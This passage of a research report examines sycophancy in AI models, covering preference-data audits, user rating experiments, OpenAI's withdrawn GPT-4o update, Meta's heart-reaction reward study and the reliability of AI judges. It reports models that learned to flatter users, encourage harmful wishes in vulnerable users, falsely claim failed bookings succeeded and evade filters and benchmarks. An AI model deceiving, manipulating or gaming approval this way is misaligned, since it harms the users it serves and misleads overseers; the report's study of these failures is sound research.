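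The "hardest" claims are those to which Claude 2 gave the highest probability of being true. There are only about 33 of them, so the 45% represents about 15 choices. Some are also not clearly errors. For example, the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing" is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers acknowledge that a few of the misconceptions may be true.

Five crowd workers then compared each persuasive falsehood with the correction that explained the mistake, making 1,330 judgments in total. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers hadn't written the prompts and were told not to look anything up, so their mistakes look more like failures to spot errors than like a preference for agreement. Researchers could test this by showing other workers the same two paragraphs without the user's opinion.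 If those workers chose the falsehood just as often, agreement with the user would have played no part.

When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, but no new facts, the same preference model selected truthful answers more often. It could evidently detect some of the falsehoods that it had otherwise scored highly, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain its choices.

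Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to shift its answer towards the user's belief or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated such mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more to whether the user liked the work. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

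### What audits of preference data found

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in the three collections described earlier. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

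Most often, the preferred and rejected answers were equally agreeable. These ties made up 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. In the remaining comparisons, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF result is close to what Sharma and colleagues found in the same collection with a different method.

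The next table breaks the result down by type of claim. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
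| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about moral or personal matters | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about moral or personal matters | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Annotators are right to prefer agreement in the first two rows, because an answer that disputes a valid claim is worse. HH-RLHF roughly follows the desired pattern, with a large gap where users were right and a small one where they were wrong on moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena does not, because its largest gap is in the last row. From low to high stakes, the overall gap also grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, while it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

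Some annotators seem to dislike unearned agreement. In Community Alignment, when users made unsupported claims about themselves, the less agreeable answer led by 7.7 points. Across the whole collection, annotators picked the single most agreeable of four answers only 5.3% of the time.

Even annotators who never make a mistake can produce data that teach a reward model to favour agreement. Suppose users are right about 80% of their claims, and annotators always pick the correct answer. Agreeing answers then win 80% of the comparisons with answers that disagree. A reward model that can't tell which claims are true will learn to score agreeing answers higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, even when the claim is false. Replacing the annotators wouldn't fix this, because their choices were already correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this kind of overgeneralisation and recommend rebalancing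 the data by type of claim before training.

If this happens in practice, reward models that know less should depend more on the user's suggestions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It measured how often a reward model that had judged a question correctly switched to a wrong answer once the user suggested it. Across four sets of questions, a Skywork reward model with 0.6 billion parameters switched 34–60% of the time, while a version with 8 billion switched 20–37% of the time. DeBERTa, an older and simpler model, switched on 87% of grade-school mathematics questions. Annotators alone can't easily explain differences this large between reward models.

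*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were not significantly more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. In these data, people seem to have rewarded a gentle manner more than endorsement of the user's view. A developer who penalised both would remove something that users may reasonably want.

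*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that human annotators did not, on average, prefer openly flattering answers. The researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy". A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy, so both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about half the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a preference as small as 56%.

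That study also shows the risk of correcting for a bias that people may not have. The researchers retrained reward models on extra examples in which the sycophantic answer was always rejected. This raised the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority on the sycophancy pairs from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did.

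### How users rate answers that take their side

People judging answers about their own conduct show a clearer preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 people in the United States took part in three experiments. The first two used four disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the person posting is in the wrong. In all four, the voters had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant imagined being the poster and read one reply, which either took the poster's side or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

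In the 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain how they kept the replies comparable. They used GPT-4o's own replies as the affirming ones. To produce the critical ones, they had GPT-4o rewrite those replies to follow a human commenter's arguments while keeping the original style.

Participants rated the affirming replies higher in quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again. A warmer, more human-like style did not significantly change the quality ratings, so friendliness doesn't explain the result.

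The confidence interval for the third experiment implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, a randomly chosen participant from the affirming group would give a higher rating than one from the critical group about 59% of the time. This is close to the figure for untied comparisons in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The match may be a coincidence, since annotators for those datasets compared two answers while each participant in the experiment rated one AI, but it suggests an effect of similar size.

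These experiments show that people preferred agreement, but not that they knowingly preferred bad advice. Participants who received affirming replies became more convinced that they were in the right, so they may have rated the reply highly because they believed it. In the preprint, participants described the affirming AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. This preference may also depend on taking the poster's side, because the forum's voters, who had no stake in the dispute, had blamed the poster.

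Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The difference between the two could therefore come from people rewarding agreement, penalising criticism, or both. They note that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to separating reward from penalty by including an ordinary assistant. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, an "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. Participants rated the assistants on five-point scales.

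| Version | Right answers left after repeated pushback | Result in users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction; less trusted than the ordinary version |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | No significant difference from either sycophantic version |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |

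The middle column comes from a separate benchmark of factual questions, in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Participants in the discussions never saw the benchmark answers, and they discussed topics with no agreed right answer, so they weren't choosing falsehood over truth.

The objective version scored about 0.8 points lower than the others for respect and about 0.5 to 0.6 lower for satisfaction. Making the ordinary assistant more sycophantic did not detectably raise its ratings. This may be partly because the ordinary version was already agreeable, matching the user's stated view on 71.7% of the questions in one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. If these results hold more widely, user ratings would discourage developers from building the most candid assistant but wouldn't keep rewarding more flattery.

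Naveed and Fain didn't vary agreement and tone separately, so participants may have objected to the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) gives its sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants the same instructions on tone and format, and varies only how they respond to a person's views. Collecting quality ratings with this design would show whether developers need to make corrections more polite or stop relying on users' opinions of those corrections.

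### Errors that annotators miss

Annotators can reward false answers even when no user has stated an opinion. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to check language models' summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for specific kinds of error. The models wrote some texts normally and others under instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. The researchers then checked 300 of the texts themselves, as a stand-in for expert judgment.

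The earlier bound on Youden's index (J) shows that the workers' verdicts can have revealed little about factual accuracy. If we count an error-free verdict as approval, and the researchers' error rates are correct, J is at most the share of texts the workers flagged divided by the share that contained errors.

| Style of text | Workers found factual errors in | Researchers found them in | Highest possible J |
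|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

The last column assumes that every error the workers flagged was real, so the true values are probably lower. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so their rates are imprecise. Even so, workers were close to yes-men on factual accuracy when they read authoritative texts. Those texts contained at least as many errors as the normal ones, but workers flagged only half as many.

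Yet the same workers didn't approve everything. To test their attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt, and the workers marked it down more than 97% of the time. The workers also noticed irrelevant and badly formatted answers. Removing inattentive workers would therefore not have solved the problem, since even attentive workers need longer to check a fact than to notice that an answer is off topic.

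The annotators had little time to check the texts. Their instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p per pair of texts, at a median rate of just over £13 an hour. That works out at less than three minutes to check both texts for several kinds of error.

People can do much better under other conditions. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) used 14 academics and graduate students, who practised first, spent about six minutes on each case and had a second person verify every label. In a check on a sample of cases, expert annotators averaged an F1 score of 95.7, which means they found most of the errors and raised few false alarms. The researchers also chose tasks with objective answers, which may explain some of the improvement.

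Errors also have little influence on overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group score the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Scores correlated with how assertive a text sounded, at 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour confident writing, whether or not the writing agrees with the user.

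Having workers go through the list of possible errors before giving an overall score was an inexpensive way to make their scores reflect those errors more closely. The checklist can't help with errors that workers don't find.

### Few clear yes-men

None of these studies found a large group of annotators who approve everything. Such a group would have been hard to detect, since most preference data consist of comparisons, in which a yes-man looks like someone guessing.

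The nearest evidence concerns annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give an answer on the spot without holding any real opinion, especially on questions of value. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators leaned in one direction, so their errors don't average out.

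But a filter for inconsistency would miss a true yes-man. Someone who gives every answer full marks is perfectly consistent.

### From experiments to paid annotation

Paid annotators differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make the bias smaller or larger. The people in the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain were users, or imagined they were, judging an AI that was talking to them. Their ratings are a better guide to thumbs-up ratings from users than to those from annotators, who often judge answers to a stranger's prompt and so have less reason to feel criticised. HH-RLHF falls in between, because its workers judged answers as if they had written the request.

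Annotators also usually see two answers side by side, and a correction in one can alert them to a mistake they would have missed if they had read only the agreeing answer. This may partly explain why the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment usually chose correctly, even against falsehoods selected for their persuasiveness. But those workers judged short paragraphs on common misconceptions, and errors in long technical answers could be much harder to spot.

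Instructions and recruitment also differ between projects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's focus on diverse values may have led its annotators to judge differently from Chatbot Arena's voters, who could pick whichever answer they liked. Developers don't usually publish their current annotation data or guidelines, so outsiders can't tell which public dataset their data most resembles.

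The behaviour of finished models can't show whether human annotators reward agreement, because models can also learn to agree from other sources. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models abandoned correct answers to factual questions when a user objected, using 1,000 questions and 11 differently worded objections. Models could pick up this habit from preference data on neutral subjects, depending on which "teacher" model had generated the data.

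## What happened when user approval became a reward

Unlike most paid annotators, users judge answers to their own questions, and the model may know a good deal about them by the time they do. Their ratings cost the developer nothing, which makes them tempting to use as a reward.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot was flattering them absurdly. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before every conversation, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

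OpenAI first explained on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

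OpenAI's two accounts don't quite match. The first describes training its models with thumbs ratings as normal practice, while the second describes the ratings as an addition. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on the ratings before, since it had collected them for years.

A small calculation shows how such changes could add up. Suppose the main signal scores correcting a user's false statement 0.6 higher than agreeing with it, and users' ratings score agreeing 0.4 higher. If the ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the correction's lead is

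$$0.6(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.6 - w.$$

Giving user ratings a weight of 0.3 cuts the correction's lead over agreement from 0.6 to 0.3. If two other changes each cut it by another 0.2, agreement wins by 0.1, although none of the three changes alone would have put it ahead. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that could affect the launch decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. However, OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had already rewarded the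 model for earning thumbs-up, so good thumbs ratings couldn't show whether its answers deserved them.

Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested them on users. The winner, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

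Releasing the candidate model that users like best is a form of best-of-N selection, with users in place of the reward model. A company that chose its releases this way would be optimising for approval even if it removed thumbs ratings from training.

The evidence that the ratings helped cause the problem comes only from OpenAI. The company published neither the weights of its reward signals nor a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Employees gave the reporters a similar explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked, but this isn't an independent test. Some evidence also suggests that the ratings weren't the only cause. The late March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, as chief executive Sam Altman said publicly. If OpenAI added the ratings to the reward only in April, they can't explain the March version's sycophancy.

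### A measured case at Meta

Meta has published the figures missing from OpenAI's accounts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji, or "Love reaction", from users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward relative to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

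| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows an unintended effect of training. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models became more likely to try to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user whose messages were unclear.

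Approval rose while a separate measure of quality fell, an example of objective decoupling in a live product. The experiment provides less evidence about agreement. The models became more cheerful, but Han and colleagues didn't report whether the models also endorsed more false claims. The reward model did sometimes give justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

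Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so a few enthusiastic users can supply much of the data. If 2% of users react twenty times as often as everyone else, they account for 29% of all reactions.

### Training on users who reward harmful answers

A model can also learn which users will approve of a bad answer, and give bad answers only to them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) showed this with simulated users in four settings.

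| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool has failed out of the user's sight | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication | Play down the risks |
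| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad. They updated the model on these examples with KTO, which learns from individually labeled examples instead of pairs, and started the next round with the updated model.

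The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded it. Williams and colleagues found the same with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

A later experiment made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful wishes, and the others didn't. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

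It could tell them apart because each conversation began with a profile, like the notes a chatbot with memory might keep. A gameable user's profile might mention a tendency to follow suggestions without questioning them. To check that the model wasn't just reacting to descriptions of gullible people, the researchers tried other clues, this time with half of the users gameable:

- **A favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people it knew to be gullible.
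- **Faint hints in the user's message.** With no profile to go on, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message, but not after two.
- **Nothing at the start.** Both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so only their later replies could identify them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

### Why a recognisable minority matters

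In the running example, some evaluators add 0.8 to the score of any answer that agrees with the user. If the learner can't tell evaluators apart, these must make up more than three-quarters of the total before agreeing earns a higher score. If the learner can recognise them, this threshold no longer applies to the group as a whole.

It applies instead to $p$, the probability that this user rewards agreement, given everything the model has seen in the conversation. Without any clues, $p$ is the share of all users who reward agreement, and a share of 2% doesn't change which policy earns the highest reward. With perfect clues, $p$ is 1 for those users and 0 for everyone else, so the policy with the highest reward agrees with the 2% and corrects the rest.

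Users in the group now get bad answers however small the group is, and its size only determines how many people are affected. Average approval rises from 1.000 to 1.004, which a developer would hardly notice, but users in the group lose 0.6 of latent reward on each bad answer.

Several imperfect clues can together be enough to identify these users. If 2% of users belong to the group, the odds that a given user does start at 1 to 49. Agreeing is worthwhile only at odds better than 3 to 1, so the combined evidence must be more than 147 times as common among these users as among others. Two independent clues that are each ten times as common raise the odds only to about 2 to 1, but a third raises them to about 20 to 1. The model doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training strengthens whatever pattern earned approval. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more clues to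 use. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

The same reasoning suggests that the 75% and 20% figures depended on the mix of users. If only 2% of users had been gameable and the model had behaved the same way, 93% of the harmful conversations would have been with users who marked them down, so training would have discouraged the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to change with the mix.

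Paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as those for HH-RLHF did.

These experiments show that targeting can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The researchers picked situations where they expected trouble, the booking tool always failed, and no real person rated anything. But real users sometimes reward answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Severe cases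 were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. That is limited reassurance if a model can recognise the users concerned, because it could still target them.

### Filters, safety data and benchmarks

One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Such data may show a model how to answer harmful requests in general without covering the particular users who reward harmful answers.

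The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one with written principles and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's error messages and that hiding errors was deception.

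The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on the trained models, and the scores often barely changed, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy-talk model scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the therapy-talk model's benchmark scores without making it less harmful.

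A benchmark question about trivia or a poem contains none of the clues that trigger the behaviour. A tester can find it only by examining conversations like those in training and comparing how the model responds to different kinds of user. Even then, a language model checking the answers detected open encouragement of drug use more reliably than subtle steering.

### What users know that annotators don't

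Users know what they meant by a question and often whether the answer worked, and no annotator can replace that information. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

Their data give this argument some support. Among new Meta AI users, a rate of Love reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The reward model's average scores for ten earlier chatbot versions also correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions those versions produced in live tests.

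Ratings predict whether people will like a chatbot and keep using it, but these results don't show that its answers are good. HH, the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, also brought people back more often. Meta hadn't directly trained any of the ten earlier versions to earn hearts, and a reward model can become less reliable once training starts to exploit its mistakes.

How much a rating reveals depends on what the user can check before giving it. A programmer who has run the code knows whether it works, but someone whose chatbot falsely confirms a hotel booking may give a thumbs-up and discover the error only on arrival. Asking again later would catch that error but not all others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that some users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, but most users who had acted on false beliefs Claude had endorsed went on believing them. These users would probably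 still have given a positive rating later.

Complaints may be more useful than praise. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the rating gives a reviewer a specific answer to examine. The reviewer still has to decide what went wrong, because a user may also reject an answer that corrects them.

Han and colleagues suggest another safeguard, which they haven't tested. A developer could count hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, instead of adding the reward for hearts to the reward for helpfulness. Hearts could then no longer make up for an unhelpful answer, and users would decide between good answers on matters such as tone. The safeguard would depend on the quality of the helpfulness score, which itself comes from annotators.

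### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the faster model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

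If OpenAI used the same kind of scoring in training and in testing, part of this improvement may be limited to behaviour the scorer can detect. OpenAI also continued to train another part of the system on user preferences. GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each question, learns from those preferences, from when users switch models, and from measured correctness.

OpenAI also still had commercial reasons to please users. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

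Anthropic has tested its models for sycophancy since 2022. In a post on users' wellbeing, it reported that its 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations, where one model plays the user and another grades the transcript. In a harder test, the models continued real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These rates are hard to interpret on their own because the test wasn't limited to conversations that had gone wrong, but Anthropic saw significant room for improvement.

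Anthropic attributes the differences to a trade-off between warmth and candour. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and made Opus 4.5 push back less. Users' reactions can therefore influence a model through the developer's decisions, even when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings aren't used as a reward.

The rate of sycophancy also depends on the topic. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people sought advice about their own lives. The figure was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Across topics, the rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

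Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic then tested the resulting models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared by pressing a thumbs button. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, though other changes between the two models may have contributed. In this test, a grader rather than the user decided whether the new answer was good.

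## AI judges that approve nearly everything

The graders in Anthropic's tests are language models, and developers now use such AI judges for much of the feedback that people once gave. Some, but not all, of these judges are nearly yes-men, and a judge that is careful with easy cases can approve almost anything when the cases get harder.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models write feedback explaining the mistakes in 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then labelled each piece of feedback valid or invalid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 items, and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the AI judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

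A judge with exactly these rates approves 96% of good work and 75% of bad work, so its J is 0.21. It labels about 91% of the items correctly, but a judge that approved everything would score 92.5%. Choosing a judge by accuracy would therefore favour the yes-man. It would also count against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Gemini's J is higher, at 0.37, but its accuracy is only about 82%.

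### What a low J does to measured quality

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are valid. The judge with a J of 0.21 approves

$$0.70 \times 0.96 + 0.30 \times 0.75 = 0.897,$$

or about 90% of them. A developer who takes that figure at face value will think a tenth of the answers are bad when the true share is three-tenths. If a better model gives valid answers 90% of the time, the judge approves 94%. The judge still puts the two models in the right order, but a real difference of 20 points has shrunk to 4, because J multiplies every difference in quality. (It also slows training, as described earlier.)

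At least one judge in the study was too strict rather than too generous. For one model whose feedback was 92.8% valid, the 14 judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the lowest estimate was the furthest off.

### Majority votes and minority vetoes

Developers often ask several judges and go with the majority. That works when each judge is right more often than not, but these judges are usually wrong about bad work, so a majority vote is even more likely to approve it. If 14 judges each reject a bad item 25% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least eight of them approve it about 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a single judge.

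In the study, a majority of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 4%. It was higher because some mistakes were obvious to most of the judges, but more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14.

Jain and colleagues propose a *minority veto*, a milder form of the unanimity rule described earlier for safety sign-offs, which rejects an item if at least a set number of judges reject it. If the judges' errors were independent, a veto by four of the 14 would catch 48% of bad items and approve 99.8% of good ones. In practice it caught 30.9% and approved 95.5%, for a J of 0.26. Its largest error in estimating the six models' quality was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. However, choosing the threshold of four required human labels, and no veto can reject an item that every judge approved.

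Shared errors limit the accuracy of any panel of judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when judges' votes are correlated. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives their majority an accuracy of 94% when their errors are independent, but only 82% when the correlation between their votes is 0.5.

### Correcting the estimate

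A developer who knows a judge's two approval rates can work backwards from its verdicts. If the judge approves a share $A$ of all answers, the share $g$ that are really good is

$$g = \frac{A - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

With the figures above, $(0.897 - 0.75)/0.21$ recovers the true 70%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies this correction to AI judges and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Because the formula divides by J, a weak judge's low J magnifies any error in the inputs. A developer who believed that this judge rejected 20% of bad work, when it rejected 25%, would put the share of good answers at 61% instead of 70%.

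Jain and colleagues apply the same idea to all their judges at once. Every judge assessed every model, which gives 196 approval rates. Their regression fits a quality level for each model and a pair of rates for each judge to these approval rates, while staying close to any available human labels. Without human labels, it was off by as much as 15.8 points, since lenient judges and good answers both produce high approval rates. With labels for one model's output, it matched the best voting rule. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

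That result is less impressive than it sounds. The labels for five models cover about 5,000 items, and labelling on that scale took roughly 200 hours. The six models were also similar, with five of them between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Without the AI judges, guessing the average of the other five models would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression also assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every model it assesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the rates vary between kinds of output.

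Any such correction fixes only the average. A developer can learn from it that 30% of the answers are bad but not which ones, so the correction can't turn a lenient judge's verdicts into good rewards for individual answers.

### Judges released since

No judge in *Beyond Consensus* is newer than mid-2025. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, some much newer, on 1,019 recordings of AI agents attempting tasks on computers and phones. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, saw the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Human annotators had determined the correct answers. A harder subset of 284 recordings came mostly from cases the annotators had at first disagreed on.

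The table gives approval rates for five of the judges.

| Judge | Successes approved | Failures approved | J | Hard successes approved | Hard failures approved | J on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 0.80 | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 20% | 0.78 | 91% | 55% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 12% | 0.75 | 43% | 35% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 0.66 | 91% | 83% | 0.08 |
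| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 54% | 0.46 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 0.00 |

The best judges are clearly not yes-men on ordinary cases. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, approves nearly everything on the hard cases, although its verdicts on the full set are informative. GPT-4o approves most of the failures among the hard cases and GPT-5 rejects most of the successes, which gives them the same J.

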